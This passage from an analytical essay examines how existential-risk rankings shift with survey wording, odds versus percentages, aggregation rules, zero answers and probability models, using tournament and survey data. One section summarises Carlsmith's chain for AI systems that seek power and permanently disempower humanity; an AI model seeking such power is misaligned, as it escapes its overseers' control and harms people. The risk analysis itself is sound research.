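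The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so it is unclear which mattered more. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader blamed the format, saying that people see odds mostly with lotteries and other long shots, and percentages with things like elections. To this reader, 0.1% felt like a low estimate and "1 in a thousand" like a high one. Another reader blamed the examples and proposed a test. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as a death by lightning (0.0003%), and another would answer in odds after seeing only common ones, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). A third possible explanation is that people who are asked a question again, beside a list of very rare events, conclude that their first answer was too high.

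The institute's later work suggests that the examples affected people's answers a good deal. Karger said that when the researchers removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or meant only that the risk was very low. Either way, someone who gives the lowest available number to AI, nuclear war and asteroids ranks all three equally, and the researchers' choice of examples determines the size of the estimate.

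Percentages have a similar problem. Karger recalled a New York Times podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and was asked whether that meant no chance of extinction. As Karger paraphrased it, she answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Other surveys of Americans that used percentages have also produced high figures. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, which surveyed 395 people, found a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years, the same as among the public in the XPT. The two surveys may agree only because people treat a percentage scale in the same way each time. Rethink Priorities (2024) cited its own earlier survey, in which the median for extinction by AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

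### Would experts change their answers too?

The reader who had blamed the format asked whether experts' estimates were also a product of it, and suggested that a median of 2% might have been 1 in 50,000 if the experts had been asked for odds. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee said it was probably smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

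The reader accepted this but pointed out that six orders of magnitude leave a lot of room. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI would become 0.00038%, and the AI experts' 3% would become 0.0003%. The best-known disagreement in the tournament would disappear, and the experts would be slightly less worried than the superforecasters.

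The ranking could change if a different answer format shifted estimates for some hazards more than others, and there is reason to expect this. Forecasters can base an estimate for asteroids on astronomical records, whatever scale they answer on, but they have no such record for AI. The superforecasters put extinction from non-anthropogenic causes at 0.0043%. If that figure stayed the same, a 90-fold fall in their estimate for AI, far smaller than the fall in the public survey, would put AI below it.

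Grace, Stewart and colleagues considered whether the same effect might distort their survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They thought it might to some degree, but noted that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. They inferred that further examples of risks were unlikely to make respondents answer radically lower. This inference is weak, because people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject. The direct test is to put the odds question to experts and superforecasters, which Karger said the institute had not done as of September 2024.

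### Learning to ask about small probabilities

The institute had planned research on the problem since the tournament. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explained that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but overweight it when asked to think about it. A survey on extinction asks people to think about such events. The institute proposed to test whether top forecasters' judgements of tiny probabilities are consistent with one another, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true answer. It also wanted to try asking for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning.

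Karger demonstrated the method on Luisa Rodriguez, who first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably killed more people and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so the reference point removed most of the error. It also shows that a reference point can raise an estimate as well as lower it. But Rodriguez already knew something about bees and lightning, whereas nobody knows as much about how AI might cause extinction. Karger hoped to move gradually from familiar risks to less familiar ones, for example by asking how likely a random person will be to die from lightning in 50 years' time.

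By then the forecaster Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on such methods. In forecasts from a few hundred people, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether the result would last.

Readers of Morris's post suggested simpler improvements. One was to ask first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a figure within it. Another was to show people what their answers implied and let them revise. Someone who gave 1% for all biological risks and 0.8% for natural pandemics would learn that they had said natural pandemics made up 80% of the biological risk. This would be particularly useful for a ranking, because it makes people compare hazards directly. Grilo suggested breaking extinction into several questions, and expected this to lower estimates. The probabilities of successive steps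 multiply, so ten steps with a 50% chance each give an overall chance of only about 0.1%. Splitting a hazard into alternative causes has the opposite effect, because the probabilities of alternatives add up.

### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues' survey is the best evidence on how much wording affects specialists' answers, because they randomly assigned different versions of a question. In autumn 2023 they contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 15% took part. Some participants received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

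| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of advanced AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for all the ways together. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The medians were the same in the group's 2022 survey. Support theory would explain the inconsistency, since only one of the two questions names a specific danger.

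The time limit made little difference. Researchers who considered only the next 100 years gave the same median as those who considered all of the future, and a mean less than two percentage points lower. Either the researchers expected nearly all the danger to come within a century or they paid little attention to the time limit.

Other questions in the survey show larger effects. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave some people a set of years and asked for the probabilities, and gave others a set of probabilities and asked for the years. The date by which the chance reached 50% was 34 years away in one version and 17 in the other. Changing "every task" to "all occupations" moved the combined forecast from 2047 to 2116, although the two milestones are almost the same. The wording can therefore change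 an estimate of AI risk by 2100 if that estimate is based on when such machines arrive.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reused the first question in the table to poll the audience at a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. They added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" and replaced the blank for a number with seven ranges. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median was in the 40–60% range before and the 60–80% range after. Too much changed between the surveys to isolate the effect of wording. The audience had chosen to attend, which may account for most of the difference from the researchers' 5%.

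The seven ranges would be useless for ranking existential risks, because the lowest is "under 5%" and the XPT's median probabilities of extinction by 2100 would fall into it for every individual hazard, among both experts and superforecasters. To calculate averages, Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so an answer from someone who believed the risk was one in a million would have been counted as 2.5%.

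### Four ways to combine the answers

Suppose *n* judges give probabilities *p*₁, …, *pₙ* for the same hazard. An aggregation rule combines these into one number, and organisers mostly use one of four rules.

A careless or extreme answer can barely move the median, or middle answer. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the XPT questions that had resolved by 2025, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. That is good evidence for combining forecasts, but it doesn't show that the median is better than the other rules, or that it works for forecasts of extinction.

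The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number:

*M* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The mean is correct if one judge is right and each is equally likely to be that judge. It also keeps the parts of a risk consistent with the total, which medians do not. But very high answers dominate it. If one judge in a hundred says 50%, the mean is at least 0.5%, even if the other 99 say one in a billion.

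The geometric mean multiplies the answers and takes the *n*th root:

*G* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

When answers are combined by their geometric mean, one that is ten times too high cancels one that is ten times too low. This suits small risks, where people disagree by factors rather than by percentage points, but it can give inconsistent results for larger probabilities. If one judge says 10% and another says 90%, the geometric mean is 30%. Their implied probabilities that the event will not happen, 90% and 10%, also have a geometric mean of 30%, so the two results add up to 60% instead of 100%.

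The geometric mean of odds removes this inconsistency. It converts each probability into odds, takes the geometric mean of those, and converts the result back into a probability:

*o*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)

*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

*P* = *O* / (1 + *O*)

The judges who said 10% and 90% have odds of 1/9 and 9, whose geometric mean is 1, or 50%. This rule also gives the same result whether the judges update on new evidence by Bayes' theorem before or after their answers are combined. Evidence that is twice as likely if the disaster is coming than if it isn't doubles every judge's odds, and therefore doubles the combined odds. The order matters when averaging probabilities: for judges at 10% and 0.1%, updating each one on this evidence and then averaging gives 9.2%, while averaging first and then updating gives 9.6%.

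An organiser can adapt the rules to give some judges more weight, as the classical model does.

### One dissenter among five

The rule for combining answers can reverse a ranking even when the answers stay the same. Suppose four of five judges put the probability of hazard A at 0.1% and the fifth puts it at 20%, while all five put hazard B at 1%. A ranks higher by the mean (4.08% to 1%), but B ranks higher by the median (1% to 0.1%).

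| Rule | Hazard A | Hazard B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 1% | B |
| Mean | 4.08% | 1% | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.29% | 1% | B |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.30% | 1% | B |

Under the mean, the fifth judge's answer is enough to put A first, as any answer above 4.6% would have been. Under the geometric mean of odds, the fifth judge would have to put the probability of disaster above 99% to move A into first place. Under the median or the ordinary geometric mean, no answer from one judge could put A first.

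The right rule depends on why the fifth judge disagrees. If that judge misread the question, the median is best, because it discards the mistake. If all five are estimating the same thing and their errors are as likely to be tenfold too high as tenfold too low, the geometric means make sense. But if there is even a one-in-five chance that the fifth judge understood a danger the others missed, the risk from A is at least 4%, and a government that used the median would neglect the larger threat. The numbers don't show which situation applies, so an organiser needs to read the judges' reasons before choosing a rule.

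### The tournament's forecasts under each rule

Grilo calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds for the XPT's forecasts, in addition to the medians and means. The table gives all four measures as yearly risks of extinction, in chances per million. The two geometric means agree to three digits because odds and probabilities are almost equal when both are small.

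| Rule | AI | Nuclear war | Non-anthropogenic causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 129 | 12.8 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 1,200 | 208 | 84 |
| Either geometric mean | 54.8 | 9.4 | 0.47 |

The highest figures for AI and nuclear war are each about 22 times the lowest, and the highest for non-anthropogenic causes is 179 times the lowest. AI still ranks first, nuclear war second and non-anthropogenic causes last under every rule for combining forecasts. The forecasts for all three hazards are skewed in the same direction, so a rule that raises one raises the others.

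Switching from the median to the mean changes the gaps between risks more than it changes their order. Nuclear war is 20 times as likely as non-anthropogenic causes (such as asteroids) by the median, but only 2.5 times as likely by the mean. A few participants gave very high answers for non-anthropogenic causes, which raised the mean much more than the median.

The order holds only if the same rule applies to every row. Using the geometric mean for AI and the mean for nuclear war would put nuclear war first by a factor of almost four. Using the mean for non-anthropogenic causes too would put AI last. Anyone compiling a ranking from several studies could make this mistake without noticing, because one study may report medians and another means.

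The ranking also depends on whether the forecasts used are optimistic or pessimistic. Grilo found that at the 5th percentile, which only one forecaster in twenty falls below, nuclear war was about seven times as likely as AI to cause extinction. At the 95th percentile, AI was more than eleven times as likely as nuclear war. Forecasters disagreed far more about AI, for which the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th, than about nuclear war, for which it was 5,760 times the 5th. Grilo concluded that how optimistic or pessimistic a forecaster is matters much more than which of the usual rules an analyst picks to combine the forecasts. Analysts can use this spread to calculate how often each hazard would rank first.

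### Answers of exactly zero

Grilo's geometric means leave out some participants, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. If a hundred judges say 50% and one says 0%, both the geometric mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds are zero. With odds, a single answer of 100% makes the combined probability 100%, and the result is undefined if the panel's answers include both 0% and 100%.

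Several XPT participants gave such answers.

| Extinction caused by | Forecasts | Exactly zero | Of these, from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 163 | 7 | 6 |
| Nuclear war | 161 | 10 | 8 |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 159 | 9 | 6 |
| Any cause | 157 | 5 | 5 |

If Grilo had kept the zeros, all three hazards would have tied at a geometric mean of zero. Grilo excluded them because nobody can be infinitely confident that humans will survive, and assumed that these forecasters meant "astronomically low". That seems likely, since three other forecasts for nuclear war were at or below one in eight trillion a year. If so, the excluded forecasters were among the most sceptical on the panel, and leaving them out makes every hazard look more dangerous. The exclusion raises the estimate for nuclear war slightly more than the one for AI, because nuclear war had more zeros.

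The alternative is to replace each zero with a very small number, which the analyst has to choose arbitrarily. Using a yearly risk of one in a billion would lower the geometric mean for AI from 55 to 34 per million and the one for nuclear war from 9.4 to 5.3. Using one in a quadrillion would lower them to 19 and 2.3. The estimate for AI is six to eight times the one for nuclear war in each case, so the ranking stays the same, but the choice of replacement can cut both estimates by well over half. Zeros affect the median much less, because a zero counts the same as any other low answer.

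Scoring rules may help to explain why forecasters with good records gave most of the zeros. *The problem with the Brier score* compares two forecasts for an event with a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1, and a forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.1125, which is worse, even though 0% means the event is impossible. A forecast of 10% would still score best, but for much rarer events, rounding down to zero makes almost no difference to the expected score. Forecasters used to this rule have therefore had little reason to distinguish a tiny chance from none.

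### One survey with two headline numbers

In the survey of AI researchers, the general question about AI advances produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a summary could accurately give the risk as 1 in 20 or about 1 in 6, depending on which average it used. Most of the difference comes from a minority of researchers who gave much higher probabilities than the rest. On a related question about how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be, one respondent in ten gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes about as bad as human extinction.

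The median is the typical researcher's estimate, while the mean is the expected estimate of a researcher picked at random. The choice between them affects a ranking whenever another hazard's probability falls between the two figures. If every member of a panel gave a second hazard a 10% probability, that hazard would rank above AI by the median and below it by the mean.

Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but a modest shift in opinion can change it a lot. When the question named the loss of control over AI, the mean rose by a fifth but the median doubled. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median may stay where it is or jump to the next round number.

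Conclusions about changes over time also depend on the rule for combining answers. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that AI researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell by about a third, from 14% to 9%, while the median did not change. A reader looking only at the mean would conclude that researchers had become less worried, and a ranking that used it could have moved AI down.

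## Mathematical models of single hazards

For some hazards, panel organisers can calculate a probability instead of asking people for one. They can use a model based on physical records, a chain of reasoning or a forecast of a smaller disaster. The result still depends on assumptions, which differ between kinds of model.

| Kind of model | Main input | Main assumption | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
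| Frequency record | Dates of past events | The rate has not changed | Asteroids, volcanoes |
| Extrapolation | Sizes of smaller events | Huge events follow the same curve | Epidemics, solar storms |
| Survival bound | How long humans have existed | The risk has not risen | All natural causes together |
| Chain of probabilities | The chance of each step | The steps cover every important route | AI, laboratory leaks |
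| Conditional extinction | A forecast of catastrophe | A guess at how often it kills everyone | Nuclear war |

### Counting past events

The simplest model assumes that events will continue at their past average rate. If the average interval between past events is *R* years, the chance of at least one event in the next *T* years is 1 − e^(−*T*/*R*), which is almost exactly *T*/*R* when *T* is much shorter than *R*. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects published intervals for natural hazards. The last column of the table converts them into a chance per century.

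| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Eruption of 1,000 km³ or more (2004 estimate) | 1.1 million years | 1 in 11,000 |
| Eruption of 1,000 km³ or more (2018 estimate) | 17,000 years | 1 in 170 |
| Flood basalt, a vast and long-lasting lava flow | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
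| Supernova close enough to do harm | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |

Astronomers can improve on the average impact rate because they can track individual asteroids. They have traced about 95% of the large ones. If none of these is on course to hit Earth, the risk comes only from the other 5%, and the chance of an impact falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000, close to the published estimate of 1 in 120,000. Nobody can make a similar correction for volcanoes, and the two estimates for very large eruptions differ by a factor of 65.

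Some disasters are too rare for researchers to estimate their frequency from past cases, so they extrapolate from smaller disasters. According to Beard and colleagues, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, while Bagus assumed that deaths from influenza pandemics follow an exponential distribution. The choice of curve can affect the estimate more than the data do. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, about 3% of outbreaks that kill at least a million people would kill more than a billion. With an exponent of 1, the share would be 0.1%, and under an exponential distribution with an average of ten million deaths, it would be far below one in a trillion. All three curves could fit a short record of small outbreaks reasonably well, yet they would put pandemics in very different places in a ranking of risks.

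### What survival so far can show

Humans have survived every natural hazard so far, including any that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the length of that record to limit how dangerous nature can be. Suppose natural causes carry a constant yearly extinction rate *μ*. The probability that humans survive for at least *t* years is then

*P*(*T* ≥ *t*) = e^(−*μt*)

The higher the annual extinction rate *μ*, the less likely a species is to survive for *t* years. The probability of survival is e^(−*μt*), which equals 10% when *μ* = ln(10)/*t*. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so this rate is 2.303/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. A stricter standard, a one-in-a-million chance of survival, gives 1 in 14,000 a year.

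| Length of the record | Yearly rate at which survival had a 10% chance | Yearly rate at which survival had a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (oldest widely accepted modern humans) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (a more recent find in Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The 10% column gives the rate above which humans would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long. It does not mean that the true rate has a 90% chance of being lower, because that would require a prior belief about the rate.

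These limits provide a rare outside check on survey answers. The mean XPT forecast for extinction from non-anthropogenic causes was 84 in a million per year, above even the loosest limit in the table, about 69 in a million. The median forecast, 0.64 in a million, is below the tightest limit. This is a good reason to prefer the median for this hazard.

The choice of record also affects the ranking. An upper limit of 1 in 87,000 per year adds up to 0.09% between 2022 and 2100, slightly more than the superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear war. Only the record of the whole genus, which lowers the limit to 0.009%, puts natural causes clearly below nuclear war. If eruptions of 1,000 km³ happen every 17,000 years, that record's yearly limit of 1 in 870,000 also means that no more than about one in 50 of them can cause extinction.

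One objection to these limits is that only a species that survived can study its own past, however dangerous nature was. Researchers call the resulting gap in the record an anthropic shadow. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested its effect by adding to their model a step that early humans had to take before they could do science, such as developing language. In the simplest version, this step happens by chance at a constant rate. Even when they set that rate extremely low, the limits rose by less than a factor of two.

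A species at high risk of extinction has to develop science quickly, before it dies out. Suppose natural hazards usually wiped out a species like ours within 1,000 years, while developing science usually took a million. Most such species would die out first. The few that developed science would have done so unusually early, so their scientists would look back on about 1,000 years of survival, not the 200,000 that humans have had.

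The bound fails if the step can never happen early. If it always took exactly 195,000 years, every observer's species would have survived at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years would count as evidence. The 10% limit would rise from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed delay implausible because human groups developed at very different speeds. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. The survival of other species, such as *Homo erectus*, which lasted more than 1.7 million years, also supports the bound.

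A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen. It excludes nuclear weapons, and it only partly covers natural diseases because air travel can spread an outbreak that would once have stayed local. The record is still of some use for assessing natural diseases. For them to carry a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, modern conditions must have made them 14 to 870 times as dangerous, depending on the bound used.

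### Chains of conditional probabilities

An analyst can estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened by dividing it into steps, estimating the chance of each step given the earlier ones, and multiplying these chances. Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war this way, using four steps that begin with a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Beard and colleagues note that Hellman openly selected evidence to avoid seeming alarmist.

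The best-known chain for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that can plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy. Such systems might seek power over people because power helps with almost any goal. The table gives Carlsmith's six premises, all for the period to 2070, and shows how the final result changes when the probability of one premise moves by ten percentage points.

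| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Final result if 10 points lower | Final result if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
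| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

A ten-point change matters most for the premises with the lowest probabilities, because ten points is a larger share of 40% than of 80%. No single ten-point change moves the result far. Lowering all six probabilities by ten points gives 1.6%, and raising them all by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%. Even halving every probability would leave 0.08%, just above the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war.

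Carlsmith got results from about 1% to 40% with low and high probabilities for the premises, and said the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. A reader who thinks progress since 2021 has made the first premise certain, but keeps Carlsmith's probabilities for the other five, would get 7.9%.

Hadshar compared Carlsmith's figures with the XPT's, using the 14% combined probability of Carlsmith's first four premises as an estimate of catastrophic risk. That comparison is misleading because an XPT catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity, while the fourth premise requires only $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith's 5% for existential catastrophe is closer to the XPT's question about extinction, although it also includes futures in which people survive but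 are disempowered.

Hadshar's table also lists Fodor's estimate of a 0.0005% risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. Fodor was responding to Ord rather than Carlsmith. *Critical review of The Precipice* challenges Ord's claim that humanity faces unprecedented danger this century, most of which Ord attributed to AI. Replacing the superforecasters' 0.38% with Fodor's figure would move AI from first to last on the XPT's extinction list, below nuclear war, both kinds of pathogen and other natural causes.

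The figure may contain an error. The lowest earlier forecast that the XPT's organisers showed participants was 0.05%, which is a probability of 0.0005. If Fodor's estimate was 0.05%, AI would still fall below nuclear war but stay above engineered pathogens.

Carlsmith's 5% is about 10,000 times Fodor's 0.0005%, but a gap that large can arise without wild disagreement about any one step. Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises are equivalent to about 61% each. Someone who gave each premise a 13% chance would arrive at Fodor's number, because a difference of less than a factor of five is multiplied across all six premises.

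Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed even more. Twelve of them gave overall estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Thorstad, who gave the lowest, assigned a 0.1% chance to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth. Ten of the twelve estimates for AI are higher than the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war, and eight are higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55%. The ranking is therefore more stable than the probabilities, though people who agree to review a long report on AI risk are not a random sample.

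Soares gave the highest estimate, and argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% was much too low. One objection was that Carlsmith lists things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe, so each added premise lowers the estimated risk. Soares thought it more natural to list things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If there were six such things, each with a 61% chance given the ones before, humanity would have a 5% chance of surviving instead of a 95% chance.

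Carlsmith had anticipated part of this problem. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer chain tends to produce a lower number. They may also struggle to judge how much the truth of one premise should raise the probability of the next. To check the result, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence because Carlsmith already knew the first answer, and acknowledged this. Carlsmith also noted that some catastrophes could happen without all six premises being true, and would have added a percentage point or two for them.

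Modellers who are uncertain about the premises must also choose whether to report the mean or the median. Suppose a chain has four premises, each equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The mean result is 6.25%, but the median is 0.81%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI and reached a best estimate of 1.6%. Bates argued that means mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. But someone deciding how much to spend on prevention has reason to care about the mean, because the few bad combinations account for most of the expected harm.

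### Guessing what follows a catastrophe

Some models multiply the chance of a catastrophe by an assumed chance that it leads to extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give an example based on President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. There are no data on the share of nuclear wars that would cause extinction, but if it is 0.1%, the extinction risk in 1962 alone was at least 0.033%, nearly half of the superforecasters' figure for the whole period to 2100. If the share is 1%, the risk was ten times as high.

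Grilo (2022) applied the method to several hazards in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*. Grilo started with Metaculus forecasts of the chance that each hazard would kill more than 10% or more than 95% of people this century. Luisa Rodriguez had separately guessed the chance of extinction after losses of various sizes. For a disaster that also wrecked infrastructure and changed the climate, Rodriguez put that chance between 1% and 10% if 90% of people died, and between 10% and 30% if 99.99% died. Grilo took the geometric mean of each range, drew straight lines between the points, and guessed how often each hazard would damage infrastructure or the climate.

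| Hazard | Extinction risk |
|---|---|
| AI | 2.84% |
| Other | 0.695% |
| Nuclear war | 0.299% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.245% |
| Synthetic biology | 0.220% |
| Climate change and geoengineering | 0.0106% |

Nuclear war ranks above synthetic biology here, the reverse of Ord's order, in large part because of Grilo's guesses about damage. Grilo assumed that a biological disaster would leave roads, power lines and the climate intact. He assumed that a nuclear war would always cause major infrastructure damage or major climate change, such as a nuclear winter, and would cause both a third of the time. Changing only the one-third figure moves nuclear war up or down the list.

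| Share of nuclear wars that cause both kinds of damage | Extinction risk from nuclear war | Place among the six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | Fifth |
| One third (Grilo's guess) | 0.30% | Third |
| All | 0.56% | Third |

Nuclear war ranks below synthetic biology if the share is under about 13%. If every nuclear war damages infrastructure, this share is the chance of a severe nuclear winter. Climate modellers disagree about that chance, mainly because they disagree about how much smoke burning cities would produce and how much would reach the upper atmosphere, where it can block sunlight for years. The United States and Russia hold almost nine tenths of the world's warheads, but Xia and colleagues estimated that even a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people.

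In a nuclear model, the amount of soot affects both the chance of a catastrophe and the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction. If Reisner and colleagues are right to expect less soot, fewer wars would kill a tenth of humanity, and those that did would be less likely to kill the survivors. A ranking would be inconsistent if it used the pessimistic climate model for the chance of catastrophe and the optimistic one for the chance of extinction. But even Xia and colleagues' estimate of more than five billion deaths in a war between the United States and Russia is well short of the 90% loss for which Rodriguez guessed a 1–10% chance of extinction. Settling the dispute about soot would not test that guess.

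Grilo's calculation has other weaknesses, some of which Grilo pointed out. Metaculus users gave AI a 7.2% chance of killing more than 95% of people but gave all causes together only 4.16%, which is impossible. More than a sixth of the nuclear figure comes from wars that kill less than a tenth of humanity, because the method treats some loss of life from every hazard as certain and gives even small losses a small chance of ending in extinction. Grilo still preferred a model with guessed inputs to guessing the priorities directly. One advantage of such a model is that critics can see which guess to change.

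A ranking of existential risks also depends on the chance that survivors of a catastrophe never recover. Suppose this chance is the same for every hazard. In the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100, nuclear war is more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%) and more likely to leave survivors if it does. Raising the chance of failed recovery therefore adds more to nuclear war's total than to AI's, and at about 14% nuclear war overtakes AI at the top of the ranking. Nobody knows whether the true chance is above or below 14%, and it may well differ between the two hazards.

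### When the model itself may be wrong

Every result so far depends on the model being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that a calculated probability is really the chance of disaster *if the argument is sound*. The full probability has two parts:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(*X* | flawed) × *P*(flawed)

Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, in which case the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million, to the total risk. This is 100 times the model's own estimate, so it accounts for almost all the risk. Ord and colleagues used one in 1,000 for the chance of disaster given a flaw, which raises the total to about one in a million.

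A 0.1% chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who include Ord, made a small error of this kind. They give a 1 in 200 million chance of surviving for 200,000 years if the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, but their formula gives e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. The difference doesn't affect their argument.

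Mistakes can also lie in the model or in the theory behind it. In 1954 American physicists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7. They understood the theory but applied it too narrowly. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory itself was incomplete. Nobody in his day knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet.

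For a risk near the bottom of a list, the chance of an error in the calculation can be far larger than the estimated risk. Some people feared that a particle collider might create a black hole or a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States used an argument of about 30 steps to put the strangelet risk below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the study's upper limit for the risk.

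The study did have a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed Earth or the visible stars, but observers would find this even in a universe where such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the problem after the collider had been running for five years. Their correction gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion a year, but before doing the work they could not have known it would be lower.

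*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a catastrophe at the newer Large Hadron Collider in Europe below 10⁻⁴⁰. The total risk also depends on the chance that the argument behind this figure is flawed, which nobody can rule out to anything like 40 decimal places. Replacing 10⁻⁴⁰ with 10⁻²⁰ would therefore leave the total practically unchanged.

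A flawed model can overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it. This matters for a hazard put at 10%, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so doubt about the model mostly raises it. Critics might object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even someone who thought the paper 90% likely to be wrong should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

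The possibility that a model is flawed can reverse the order of hazards with very low estimated probabilities. In the invented example below, both hazards have a one in 10,000 chance of causing disaster if the model is flawed.

| | Hazard C | Hazard D |
|---|---|---|
| Model result | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million |
| Chance of a serious flaw | 1% | 0.01% |
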